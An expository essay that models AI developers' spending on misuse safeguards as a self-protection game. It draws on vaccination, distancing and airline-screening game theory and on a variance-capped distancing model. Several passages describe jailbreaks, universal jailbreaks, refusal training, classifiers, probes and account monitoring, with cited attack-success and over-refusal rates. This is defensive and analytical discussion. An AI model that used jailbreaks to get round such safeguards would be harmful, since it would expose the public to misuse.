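# Self-protection games with unequal losses, and whether limiting payoff inequality helps AI developers share safety measures

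## The question and the ideas it rests on

A self-protection game is a mathematical model in which people or organisations each decide how much to protect themselves from a harm, and each one's precautions also change the risk to the others. Vaccination is a standard case, because a vaccinated person is less likely to fall ill and less likely to infect others. Epidemiologists use these games to study why self-interested people vaccinate, or keep their distance, less than would be good for everyone. Economists have applied similar models to airline baggage checks and computer networks.

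Players in these games may have different amounts to lose. In *Nash Social Distancing Games with Equity Constraints*, Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos (2020) modelled a population with two groups, one that infection would harm a little and one that it would harm a lot, and limited how unequal their payoffs could be. In their simulations, the limit always helped the vulnerable group and sometimes helped the other group too.

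Could a similar result hold for the companies that build the most capable AI models? Several developers sell access to models that could, without safeguards, help a criminal attack a computer network or a terrorist make a weapon. Each developer can pay for defences against such misuse, and if the defences fail, some developers will lose far more than others. If a rule limited how much their outcomes could differ, would the developers protect their models better, and could all of them gain, including those with little to lose? No study so far has analysed AI developers under such a limit, so any answer has to combine the epidemic results with what is known about the companies.

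The losses are real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged failure of its safeguards. Such an order would hurt a company that depends on one flagship model much more than a company with many businesses besides AI.

In this game, a developer's loss includes only harm to itself, such as lost sales, legal claims and damage to its reputation. Outsiders harmed by an attack are not players. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because companies don't bear the full cost of that harm. "Everyone gains" therefore means only that every developer gains. The public would usually benefit from stronger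 defences too, but developers could also all save money by agreeing to spend less on defence, which would expose the public to more harm.

### Jailbreaks and shared defences

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work on only one topic, while universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

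The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong, describes the main defences. One is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for answers that human or AI judges prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, which a jailbreak can still bring out. With too much refusal training, the model also starts to turn away people with ordinary medical questions.

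Classifiers are separate filters on what a user sends and what the model writes back, and they can block an exchange that looks dangerous. A developer can make one by giving an ordinary language model a short instruction or by training a model specially for the job. Probes, which cost even less, are small programs that check the main model's internal calculations for patterns associated with harmful content. In account monitoring, the developer looks at a user's past activity as well as the current request, and may end the session, ask a human to review it or, in severe cases, go to the police.

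Any single safeguard can fail, so developers use several at once. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth, with safeguards during training, at release and in later monitoring.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. A newer version, described in full in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use. The running cost of one important defence has thus fallen a long way, which weakens one reason for leaving protection to others. Testing adds to the expense, and Anthropic put more than 1,700 hours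 of adversarial testing into the new system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, but the company still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

A defence is shared when more than one developer can use it. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are classifiers that other companies can take and run. Developers can also pass on reports of jailbreaks or pool the data they use to train their filters, and some already have an agreement to exchange information. Economists would classify these cases by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply these two tests to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A classifier that anybody may download comes close to a public good, because one company's use leaves no less for others and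 nobody is kept out. A jailbreak report that circulates only among the members of an industry body is a club good, because one member's use leaves no less for the others but outsiders do not get it.

Sharing in this sense differs from a spillover, which is the effect of one player's protection on the other players' risk. A developer that keeps its classifier to itself can still change its rivals' risk. The spillover is positive if their risk falls and negative if it rises.

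### A game with two developers

A hypothetical example defines the remaining terms. Two developers each face a 50% chance of a damaging incident in the coming year. An incident would cost the low-loss developer $60 million and the high-loss developer $90 million. Each can buy a defence for $20 million, and each defence lowers the chance of an incident by 20 percentage points for both of them. The spillover to the other developer is therefore as large as the direct effect on the buyer, which is a generous assumption.

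A player's cost is its expected loss plus its spending on protection, minus any separate benefit, which is zero in this example. Its payoff is the negative of its cost. The table gives costs in millions of dollars, with the low-loss developer's first.

| | High-loss developer does not protect | High-loss developer protects |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-loss developer does not protect** | 30, 45 | 18, 47 |
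| **Low-loss developer protects** | 38, 27 | 26, 29 |

Neither developer buys the defence, because buying raises its own cost whether or not its rival protects. The low-loss developer's cost rises from 30 to 38 if its rival does not protect, and from 18 to 26 if its rival does. For the high-loss developer, the cost rises from 45 to 47 in the first case and from 27 to 29 in the second. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

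Yet both developers would prefer the outcome at the bottom right of the table, where both protect. The low-loss developer would save $4 million and the high-loss developer $16 million. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. The developers miss it because each weighs the cost of its defence against the benefit to itself and ignores the benefit to the other.

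The gap between the two costs would also shrink, from $15 million to $3 million, which suggests why a limit on unequal outcomes might push players towards more protection. But a smaller gap does not guarantee that both gain. If only the low-loss developer protects, the gap still shrinks from its equilibrium level, to $11 million, but that developer's cost rises by $8 million. The result also depends on how unequal the losses are. Joint protection cuts the risk by 40 percentage points and costs each developer $20 million, so it benefits only a developer with more than $50 million to lose. If the low-loss developer stood to lose $30 million instead of $60 million, joint protection would raise its cost from $15 million to $23 million and would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

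Free riding means relying on others' protection instead of paying for one's own. Nobody in the equilibrium above is doing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two cases. In the first, the incentive to hold back stops a group from producing a good at all. In the second, some members produce the good and others enjoy it without contributing. Only the second case has free riders. The example in the table becomes the second case if the high-loss developer's loss rises to $150 million. That developer then does better to protect regardless of what its rival does, since protecting alone lowers its cost from $75 million to $65 million. The low-loss developer buys no protection, and its cost falls from $30 million to $18 million.

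Blomquist and colleagues see the same incentives in AI safety, where a company pays the full cost of its precautions but cannot capture all of the benefit. Askell and colleagues add that competition discourages precautions, because they take time as well as money and a company that takes them may reach the market second. They present this as a pessimistic scenario that assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, and they acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better.

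Some self-protection games have a good equilibrium as well as a bad one. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) study airlines that transfer baggage to one another. Let *p* be the chance that a bomb in the bags an airline checks in destroys its plane, *q* the chance that a bomb in bags from the other airline does so, and *L* the loss. Screening its own bags is worth *pL* to an airline if the other airline screens too, but only *p*(1 − *q*)*L* if the other doesn't, because a bomb in the transferred bags may destroy the plane anyway. When the price of screening lies between these two values, either both airlines screening or neither screening is an equilibrium. In *Interdependent Security*, a companion paper on identical players, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found this all-or-nothing pattern over a wide range of costs and risks.

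The difference affects what a rule would have to do. For airlines stuck in the bad equilibrium, a rule need only make each confident that the others will screen, because each then has its own reason to keep screening. But in the table above, a promise from one developer gives the other no reason to pay. Heal and Kunreuther place vaccination closer to the developers' case, since a person whose neighbours are vaccinated gains less from the vaccine.

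### Why epidemics come first

Epidemiology has the most developed models of voluntary protection among people with unequal losses. Kordonis and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that use games to study vaccination and another eight on changes in behaviour such as distancing and wearing masks. The spillover was simply an assumption in the table, but in an epidemic model it follows from equations for how infection passes between people who meet, so the modeller can calculate how much one group's caution lowers the other group's risk. The unequal losses also have some basis in data. In their numerical examples, Kordonis and colleagues make the loss from an infection ten times as large for the vulnerable group, which is roughly the difference in the risk of death between older and younger people with COVID-19.

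Their results are still calculations with chosen parameters, and they leave testing against real data to future work. Restrictions in such models also don't always benefit both groups. In *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, a related study from 2021, tighter limits on social contact helped the more vulnerable at the expense of the less vulnerable. Those limits applied to behaviour rather than to payoff inequality, but the finding is a reason to look for an explanation when a restriction benefits everybody.

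For the comparison with AI developers to work, two things have to carry over. The first is a positive spillover. Without it, each defence in the table would protect only its buyer, saving the low-loss developer $12 million and the high-loss developer $18 million, at a price of $20 million. Both would then be right not to buy, and a rule requiring them to buy would leave both poorer. With diseases, there is seldom any doubt that the spillover is positive. Human attackers are harder to predict because they can choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther point out that terrorists tend to target the airlines with the weakest security, so one airline's improvement can raise the danger to the rest.

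The second is a high-loss group that people can identify in advance. Age and existing illness predict fairly well who would suffer most from an infection. Without a comparable indicator for developers, nobody could say whose outcomes a rule should bring closer together. Company size is the obvious choice, but it may well mislead, since a large developer has more revenue to lose in an incident and also more money to survive one.

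## Why voluntary vaccination and distancing fall short

If a vaccine carries any cost or risk, self-interested people stop short of eliminating the disease, even when the vaccine fully protects everyone who takes it. Bauch and Earn (2004) reached this result for childhood diseases such as measles in *Vaccination and the theory of games*. Parents in their model compare the risk of the vaccine with the risk of infection, which other families' vaccinations have already reduced.

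### How much vaccination self-interest produces

The model describes a disease that circulates permanently in a population of constant size. When a child is born, the parents decide whether to vaccinate. Vaccinated children never catch the disease, people who recover from it are immune for life, and any two people are equally likely to meet. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) restates the equations, from which the result follows in a few steps.

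The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction *S* of the population is susceptible, that person infects *R*₀ × *S* others. When the number of cases is steady, each case causes one new case, so *S* must equal 1/*R*₀. This holds at any level of vaccination, as long as the disease persists.

Now let *p* be coverage, the share of newborns whose parents vaccinate them, and let *m* be the share of the population born each year, which equals the share that dies. Unvaccinated newborns join the susceptible group at the rate *m*(1 − *p*). Members of that group die at the rate *m*/*R*₀. Since the group stays the same size, everyone else who leaves it must do so by catching the disease. An unvaccinated child's chance of ever being infected is therefore

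1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *p*)).

This risk falls as coverage *p* rises and reaches zero at the elimination threshold, *p* = 1 − 1/*R*₀, above which the disease dies out.

Let *r* be the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection, both as parents perceive them. If the cost of one infection is the unit, a vaccinated child's cost is *r* and an unvaccinated child's expected cost is simply the risk of infection. Parents gain by vaccinating when that risk is above *r* and by refusing when it is below. Coverage settles where the two are equal, which gives

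*p* = 1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *r*)).

For any positive *r*, this coverage is below the elimination threshold, because 1 − *r* is less than 1. At the threshold, an unvaccinated child faces no risk of infection, so no self-interested parent would vaccinate if doing so had even a tiny drawback. If *r* is larger than 1 − 1/*R*₀, the risk of infection when nobody is vaccinated, then no parent chooses to vaccinate.

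Suppose *R*₀ is 2.5 and vaccination costs a fifth as much as infection, so *r* is 0.2. The table gives the risk and the average cost at four levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Average cost per child |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 50% (equilibrium) | 20% | 0.20 |
| 60% (elimination threshold) | 0% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

If parents decide, the equilibrium is 50% coverage, where vaccinating and not vaccinating both carry a loss of 0.20. At 60% coverage, vaccinated children still lose 0.20 and the others lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium, although losses are no longer equal. Vaccinating more than 60% would waste vaccine, and vaccinating every child would bring the average loss back to 0.20, the same as leaving the decision to parents.

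At equilibrium, the unvaccinated half of the children are free riders, since other people's vaccinations have cut their risk from 60% to 20%. The share of all children who catch the disease is the unvaccinated share times their risk, which simplifies to 1 − *p* − 1/*R*₀, so each extra vaccination prevents one infection on average. At 50% coverage, the vaccinated child gets only a fifth of that benefit, and other children get the rest.

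Still, self-interested vaccination achieves most of the possible benefit in this example, lowering the average loss by 0.40 when the most that any level of coverage could save is 0.48. As long as some parents vaccinate, the excess loss at equilibrium is *r*/*R*₀, so it shrinks in proportion to the loss from vaccinating. With a very safe vaccine, the disease would persist but few people would suffer from it.

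A vaccine is worth less to each person as more people take it, so voluntary choices can undo a partial mandate. If a rule forced 30% of parents to vaccinate in the example above, fewer of the other parents would choose to vaccinate, and total coverage would return to 50%.

Bauch and Earn also used the model to study vaccine scares. They predicted that a rise in perceived vaccine risk would tend to reduce coverage more for diseases that spread easily, such as measles and whooping cough. The formula gives this result for a scare that stops vaccination altogether, because the fall then equals the previous coverage, which is higher for more infectious diseases. For a mild scare, the formula gives the opposite result. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, coverage falls by 13 percentage points when *R*₀ is 2.5 but by only 2 when *R*₀ is 15. Bauch and Earn also expected coverage to be difficult to restore,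 even after parents' fears had greatly eased.

Random mixing is the least realistic assumption here, since people have different numbers of contacts. Tjikundi and Broom replaced it with recorded contact networks, including one of 86 people in a village in Malawi. When the loss from vaccination was less than about 39% of the loss from infection, the village network produced higher coverage than random mixing. Above that threshold, it produced lower coverage. Voluntary vaccination still falls short under recorded contacts, because on any network people lose their reason to vaccinate when the risk of infection disappears.

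### Preparing for an attack that may never come

*Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the value of the vaccine depends on whether somebody releases the virus. People can get vaccinated now or wait. Those who wait are at risk only if an attack happens, and even then they may get the vaccine in time.

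Taking the smallpox vaccine now carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risk of death from waiting is the probability of an attack multiplied by the chance of dying if one occurs. A person who waits could die from smallpox, which kills 30% of those who catch it, or from a vaccine given after the attack. Bauch and colleagues used an epidemic model to calculate the chance of catching smallpox. In their main case, an attack has a 1% probability and exposes 5,000 people, *R*₀ is 5, and the authorities begin mass vaccination two weeks after the attack.

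Under these assumptions, 19% of people would choose to be vaccinated in advance, but total expected deaths from the vaccine and smallpox would be lowest if 47% were vaccinated. Voluntary vaccination leads to 54% more deaths than that minimum. Each person's risk of death is then one in a million, the same as if everyone were vaccinated, for the same reason that the average loss at 50% coverage equaled the loss at 100% in the measles example.

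Several of these numbers are guesses, especially the probability of an attack, so Bauch and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Voluntary coverage averaged 48% and the best coverage 65%, and voluntary choice raised expected deaths by 22% on average. Voluntary coverage did not exceed the best level in any run. Within this model, the size of the shortfall is therefore very uncertain, though its direction is clear. The calculation fixes the probability of an attack in advance, so it leaves out any deterrent effect of vaccination.

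In opinion polls at the time, roughly 60% of Americans said they would choose the vaccine, which did not match the prediction. Bauch and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the danger, and calculate that self-interested people would reach 60% coverage if they believed an attack had a 4.7% probability. Selfish people can therefore have high uptake if they are frightened enough. Fear of a vaccine can have the opposite effect, and the paper cites Britain in the 1970s, where fears about the whooping cough vaccine led to a long fall in coverage and then to relatively large outbreaks.

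### Distancing has a lower ceiling

Distancing works less well than vaccination, even when everyone does it willingly, because it has to continue as long as the danger lasts and leaves people as susceptible as before. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, modelled people who choose each day how much effort to put into avoiding infection. More effort lowers a person's risk, but each addition helps less than the last. The risk also depends on everyone else's effort, which determines how many people are infectious.

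At equilibrium, nobody distances at the start of the epidemic, when infections are rare. People begin once the epidemic is well under way and stop before it has died out. If distancing is too inefficient, or the disease spreads too slowly to threaten many people, they never distance.

Reluga found that, without a vaccine or other intervention, voluntary distancing never recovers more than 30% of the loss from infection. The saving is greatest when *R*₀ is around 2. At that value, an uncontrolled epidemic infects about 80% of the population. The epidemic cannot end for good until about 50% have been infected, because while more than half the population is susceptible, each case causes more than one new case whenever people return to normal life. Even perfectly timed distancing with no drawbacks could therefore spare only about 30% of the population, which explains the limit Reluga found.

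The 30% limit is therefore mostly a consequence of how epidemics end, and the missing 70% does not measure the losses from free riding. Those losses are the difference between the equilibrium and the distancing plan that minimizes losses for the whole community. The plan always leads to smaller losses than the equilibrium. In Reluga's preliminary calculations, however, the two became more alike as *R*₀ grew and differed significantly only within a narrow range of *R*₀, so a planned response would often do only slightly better than a voluntary one.

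Distancing is more valuable when a vaccine is on its way, because someone who avoids infection until the vaccine arrives may never be infected. Reluga found that the sooner the vaccine will come, the earlier people begin distancing, and that if it comes soon enough, they continue until the day it is available.

Reluga's model gives every player the same amount to lose, unlike the model of Kordonis and colleagues, and leaves out any damage that distancing does to the wider economy.

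### When some people have more to lose

Influenza is most likely to kill elderly people, but vaccinating young people protects the elderly best, because young people pass on more infections. This means the people who could do the most good by getting vaccinated have the weakest selfish reason to do it.

Gretchen Chapman and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment, *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior* (2012). According to Medical Xpress (2012), they gave 287 undergraduates 4,000 points each and assigned them the role of a young or an elderly person. Players lost points if they got vaccinated or infected. "Young" players contributed more to the group's immunity. The researchers paid students for their own points in half the groups and based payment on the group's total in the other half.

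Under individual payment, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Under group payment, more young than elderly players vaccinated, which is the pattern that would produce the highest total, and these groups earned more points. The players were students with points at stake instead of their health, so the experiment cannot show how many real young people would vaccinate. But only the payment rule differed between the two conditions, so changing it was enough to change which players vaccinated.

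Group payment gave each student a stake in everyone else's losses. A payoff cap only limits the gap between people's results, so this experiment is better evidence for sharing losses than for capping inequality.

Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour (2026), in *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading*, found that unequal losses also reduced the total amount of protection in a simulation of 1,000 people connected at random. Each person could cooperate by paying 1 unit into a common fund, which grew and was then shared among neighbours. Cooperating also made a person much less likely to catch or transmit the disease. In one version everyone lost 5 units per infection, and in the other the loss varied between people from 0 to 10 units, with the same average.

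When costs varied between people, cooperation was lower and eliminating the disease required a more productive common fund. Noori and colleagues attribute this to the people with little to lose, who seldom cooperate and keep the infection circulating among the rest. Unequal numbers of contacts had the opposite effect. People with many contacts ran a high risk of infection, so they had a selfish reason to cooperate, and their cooperation blocked the main routes of transmission. Noori and colleagues recommend addressing unequal costs by making incentives more alike, for instance by subsidising protection or telling low-risk groups more about the dangers of infection.

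The simulation may exaggerate the harm because its players tend to copy neighbours who are doing better instead of weighing their own risks. A player with a lot to lose can therefore copy a careless neighbour who has little to lose.

A simpler model, in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information* (Amann and Alyousuf, 2026), shows that the effect can go either way. It assumes that an unvaccinated person's risk is proportional to the unvaccinated share of the population, *u*. In the first version, vaccination costs everyone the same, and losses from infection are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Let *c* be the cost of vaccination divided by the expected loss that the most vulnerable person would face if nobody vaccinated. Someone whose loss is a fraction *t* of the maximum will vaccinate if *c* is no more than *u* × *t*. People with the largest losses vaccinate first, so *t*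 equals *u* for the person who is just undecided. For that person *c* = *u* × *t* = *u*², so the unvaccinated share is √*c*.

If everybody had the average loss, half the maximum, the undecided person's condition would be *c* = *u*/2, and the unvaccinated share would be 2*c*. When *c* is 0.04, unequal losses leave 20% unvaccinated and equal losses leave 8%. When *c* is 0.36, unequal losses leave 60% unvaccinated and equal losses leave 72%. The two shares are equal at *c* = 0.25. Inequality reduces protection when the burden of protecting oneself is small, because a few people with almost nothing to lose still refuse it. It increases protection when the burden is large, because then only people with far more than the average to lose will accept it. The finding of Noori and colleagues is best read as a result about protection with a fairly small burden, and in their simulation the burden of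 cooperating was only a fifth of the average loss from infection.

Whichever case applies, too few people vaccinate. Amann and Alyousuf calculate that total losses are lowest when the unvaccinated share is √(2*c*/3), about 18% smaller than the voluntary share. The government could achieve this by subsidising one third of the cost of vaccination, without knowing who has the most to lose.

People also differ in how much they lose by protecting themselves. Someone with a weak immune system may face serious danger from both the disease and the vaccine. Amann and Alyousuf's main model therefore lets the loss from vaccination vary independently of the loss from infection. People vaccinate if their loss from vaccination is no more than their loss from infection times the risk of infection, so a large loss from infection no longer guarantees that they will vaccinate.

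Now let *c* be the highest vaccination cost, again relative to the most vulnerable person's expected loss if nobody vaccinated. If *c* is below one half, the unvaccinated share is √(*c*/2), and everyone whose loss exceeds a certain level vaccinates, even those with the highest vaccination costs. If *c* is above one half, the unvaccinated share is 2*c*/(2*c* + 1), and people with the highest vaccination costs never vaccinate, no matter how much they could lose. Amann and Alyousuf associate the first case with major waves of COVID-19 and the second with seasonal influenza.

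Their numerical example uses illustrative costs and an estimate of how easily COVID-19 passes between children. These give a *c* of about 0.40, at which the formula leaves 45% of people unvaccinated. They put the best unvaccinated share at 16%, but they omit the size of each person's loss when adding up the harm from infections. Including it raises the best share to 34%, so the voluntary outcome still falls short, but by 11 percentage points rather than 29.

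In models where only losses vary, players with the least to lose free ride on the precautions of those with the most to lose. When the cost of protection also varies, some of the most vulnerable players are unprotected and depend on precautions taken by less vulnerable ones. This difference matters for any rule that singles out high-loss players.

### Whether people really free ride

All these predictions assume that people act in their own interest and respond to what others do, but people may instead vaccinate out of habit, trust in doctors or concern for others. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, concludes that free riding is a real motive but that trust, social norms, misinformation and legal requirements also affect behaviour.

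The most direct evidence of free riding comes from the laboratory. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had groups play a computer game in which each player repeatedly decided whether to vaccinate against an imaginary influenza. Players were less likely to accept the vaccine after a round in which more of their group had taken it. This held for every combination of disease and vaccine characteristics tested. Players were also more likely to vaccinate if they had caught the disease in earlier rounds.

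Outside such games, few people know how many of their neighbours are vaccinated or think about how that affects their own risk. *Inviting free-riders or appealing to prosocial behavior?* (2013) describes an online experiment with 342 people that tested the effects of explaining this link. Some participants read a definition of herd immunity, the protection that unvaccinated people get when enough others are immune. An added sentence stressed the benefit to the individual, to society or both. A control group read nothing about herd immunity.

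In one experiment, stressing that individuals benefit from other people's immunity lowered intentions to vaccinate, while stressing the benefit to society raised them, but only if getting the vaccine took little effort. So people do free ride when the opportunity is pointed out to them, and an appeal to the common good can offset this if vaccination is easy. The experiment measured intentions, and people who say they will get vaccinated do not always do so.

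A stronger challenge comes from research on measles vaccination. In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Mexico. They asked respondents how likely and how severe they thought vaccine side effects were, and how often they thought measles kills or disables. They also asked parents whether they had vaccinated their child, and compared the answers with two predictions.

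One was the Nash equilibrium and the other a Kantian equilibrium, named after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only as they would want everyone to act. A Kantian parent who considers vaccinating with a slightly higher probability asks what would happen if all parents raised theirs in the same proportion. These parents want the best result for their own child and need not care about other people's children. In the measles example, with an *R*₀ of 2.5 and a relative cost of 0.2, identical parents reasoning this way would each vaccinate with a probability of 60%, which is exactly the elimination threshold.

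De Donder and colleagues proved that coverage in their model is always higher at the Kantian equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium. The Kantian version fitted the data better than the Nash version in all six countries. The share of parents who said they had vaccinated their child ranged from 83% in the United States to 97% in Mexico, which was higher than the model predicted for self-interested parents. In a second survey, in France and the United States, many parents gave herd immunity as a reason to vaccinate, whereas a free rider would treat it as a reason not to.

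These results are strong evidence that self-interest alone doesn't explain measles vaccination, but weaker evidence that parents reason as Kantians. De Donder and colleagues estimated the risk of catching measles from official case numbers, not from what parents believed it to be. They put the risk for an unvaccinated American child at about 0.045% by the age of five. A selfish parent who thought measles was far more common would also vaccinate, and would look like a Kantian in the data. American states also require measles vaccination for public school, although they allow exemptions. Finally, the analysis assumes that a country's parents are either all Kantian or all self-interested, so it cannot estimate the share of each.

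De Donder and colleagues describe an influenza survey by Shim and colleagues (2012), which found that the risk of infecting others had about a quarter as much influence on people's vaccination decisions as the risk of falling ill themselves. In Shim and colleagues' model, vaccination coverage would reach 27% if people were purely selfish and 34% with the measured degree of altruism, while the best level for society was 46%. Altruism therefore closed a little more than a third of the gap between selfish coverage and the best level.

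Altruism may give selfish people more room to free ride. Amann and Alyousuf (2026) add altruists to their model of unequal losses in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?* An altruist counts the losses of friends, relatives or colleagues as well as personal ones, and so vaccinates at a lower personal loss than a selfish person would. This reduces everyone's risk of infection, so some selfish people who would otherwise have vaccinated do not.

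In the example where *c* is 0.04 and everyone is selfish, 20% of people stay unvaccinated. Suppose that half of the population become altruists, and that each altruist's concern for others has the same effect as raising their own loss by a tenth of the maximum. The unvaccinated share falls to about 13% among altruists but rises to about 23% among the selfish. Overall it drops to just under 18%, still above the 16% that would minimise total losses. Amann and Alyousuf show that strong enough altruism would push vaccination past that point, and people would accept costs and side effects that outweigh the infections they prevent.

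## A distancing game with a limit on unequal payoffs

Kordonis and colleagues posted their distancing game in August 2020, revised it in April 2021 and published a journal version in 2022. They limited how far apart people's outcomes could be and left everyone as selfish as before, whereas subsidies, mandates and appeals to altruism aim to increase protection directly.

### Two groups and one choice

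The model's population is so large that no individual affects the course of the epidemic. It contains two groups, which Kordonis and colleagues call non-vulnerable (the low-loss players) and vulnerable (the high-loss players). Each person chooses a level of contact with others, between a fixed minimum and maximum, and keeps it for the whole wave.

Each person is susceptible, infected or removed (either recovered and immune, or dead). A susceptible person's risk at any moment is proportional to their own contact and to the number of infected people in public places, each weighted by their own contact. Someone who goes out a lot is therefore more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on.

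The chance of infection over the whole wave then has a simple form. Let *u* be a person's contact level and *A* the total exposure that somebody with a contact level of 1 would face during the wave. For a person who starts out susceptible, the risk of infection is

*P*(*u*) = 1 − e^(−*uA*).

A person's cost is the severity of an infection, *G*, multiplied by this risk, minus the benefit of meeting other people. The benefit increases with a person's own contact and also depends on how much others go out, since there is no one to meet if everyone else stays home. *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, by the same researchers, defines the benefit as a person's own contact multiplied by the population's average contact, plus an amount proportional to own contact for the pleasure of being out.

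Under these assumptions, each person chooses either the minimum or the maximum level of contact. The benefit rises at a constant rate as a person goes out more, but the risk rises more and more slowly, because nobody in the model catches the disease twice. So if a little more contact is worth the added risk, a lot more is too. The cost is a concave function of *u*, and a concave function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends.

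The high-loss group cuts contact first. Going from minimum to maximum contact gives members of both groups the same extra company and the same extra risk of infection, but high-loss people lose more if they are infected. So if even one high-loss person is willing to choose the maximum, every low-loss person will choose it.

### The outcome without a cap

The paper's most informative numerical example has a population that is 80% low-loss, with a severity of 8, and 20% high-loss, with a severity of 80. Contact can range from 0.5 to 0.8, and *R*₀ is 2.5. At the Nash equilibrium, 60.2% of the low-loss group choose 0.8 and the rest choose 0.5. Nobody in the high-loss group chooses 0.8. The cost is 0.185 for a low-loss person and 9.12 for a high-loss person.

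The low-loss group splits because its members would not all stick with the same choice. If everybody chose 0.5, the disease could not spread, and all of them would rather go out. If the whole low-loss group chose 0.8, more than half of its members would become infected, and many would do better to stay in. The group therefore splits in the proportion that makes the two choices equally good.

That lets us separate each cost into the expected loss from infection and the value of company. A low-loss person at 0.5 has the same risk and the same company as a high-loss person, so the difference of 8.935 between their costs must equal the risk multiplied by the difference of 72 in severity. The risk at low contact is therefore about 12.4%. A low-loss person's expected loss from infection is then 0.99, and company worth 0.81 reduces the cost to 0.185. For a high-loss person, the same company offsets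 little of the expected loss of 9.93.

### What the cap limits

Kordonis and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of people's costs, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example nearly all of it comes from the gap between the groups, since the low-loss people who go out and those who stay in are equally well off. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is

0.8 × 0.2 × (9.12 − 0.185)² ≈ 12.8.

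A variance cap above 12.8 would change nothing here. A lower cap limits the gap to √(cap/0.16), so a cap of 4 allows a gap of up to 5.

Inequality does not enter any player's cost, although the paper's subtitle mentions inequality aversion. The players agree to keep the variance below a bound and otherwise pursue their own interests. The vaccination models instead assume altruism.

A shared limit requires a different definition of equilibrium. In a game with a few players, a set of choices is a generalised Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the limit and no player can gain by changing their own choice within the limit. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) gives the standard form of this definition, which would suit a game between two AI developers because each one's decision would noticeably change the gap between their payoffs.

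The definition doesn't work in a very large population, because one person's extra outings don't change the variance and so the cap never rules out any single person's choice. *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (2019) describes this problem in general terms and concludes that the usual concept has no counterpart when individuals have no effect on the total.

Kordonis and colleagues get round this by considering small groups of people who all make the same change. Let π describe how many people of each type choose each contact level. Let *J*ⱼ(*u*, π) be the cost to a person of type *j* with contact *u*, *V*(π) the variance of costs and *C* the cap. In simplified notation, π is a generalised Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

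- *V*(π) ≤ *C*.
- Whenever people of type *j* at contact level *u* would have a lower cost at some other level *u*′, so that *J*ⱼ(*u*′, π) < *J*ⱼ(*u*, π), moving a small share ε of the population from *u* to *u*′ would push the variance above *C*, however small ε is.

In words, every change that would benefit a small group would also break the cap. If the variance is strictly below the cap, a small enough group can always move without breaking it, so the second condition allows no beneficial changes and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A cap therefore alters the outcome only where the variance exactly equals the cap.

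Suppose the cap is 5 and the variance has reached it. Some low-loss people are staying in but would prefer to go out. If a small group of them did, their payoffs would rise further above the average, and the extra infections would lower the payoffs of the high-loss group. Both effects increase the variance, so the move would break the cap. High-loss people who want to reduce their contact can still do so, because their payoffs are below the average and would rise towards it.

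### Why both groups gained

As Kordonis and colleagues tightened the cap in this example, the high-loss group did steadily better and the epidemic shrank. The low-loss group also did better than without a cap, even though the cap restrains only that group.

This is because the uncapped equilibrium is very close to the point at which the epidemic cannot grow. The table below applies the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic to the example, and is not from the paper. It assumes that few people are infected at the start and that the reproduction number is 2.5 when everybody has a contact level of 1. The risks come from solving the equation in which total exposure *A* equals 2.5 times the population average of *u* × *P*(*u*). The high-loss group stays at 0.5 throughout.

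| Low-loss people at high contact | New infections per early case | Risk at low contact | Risk at high contact | Share of population infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.2% (no cap) | 1.09 | 12.1% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
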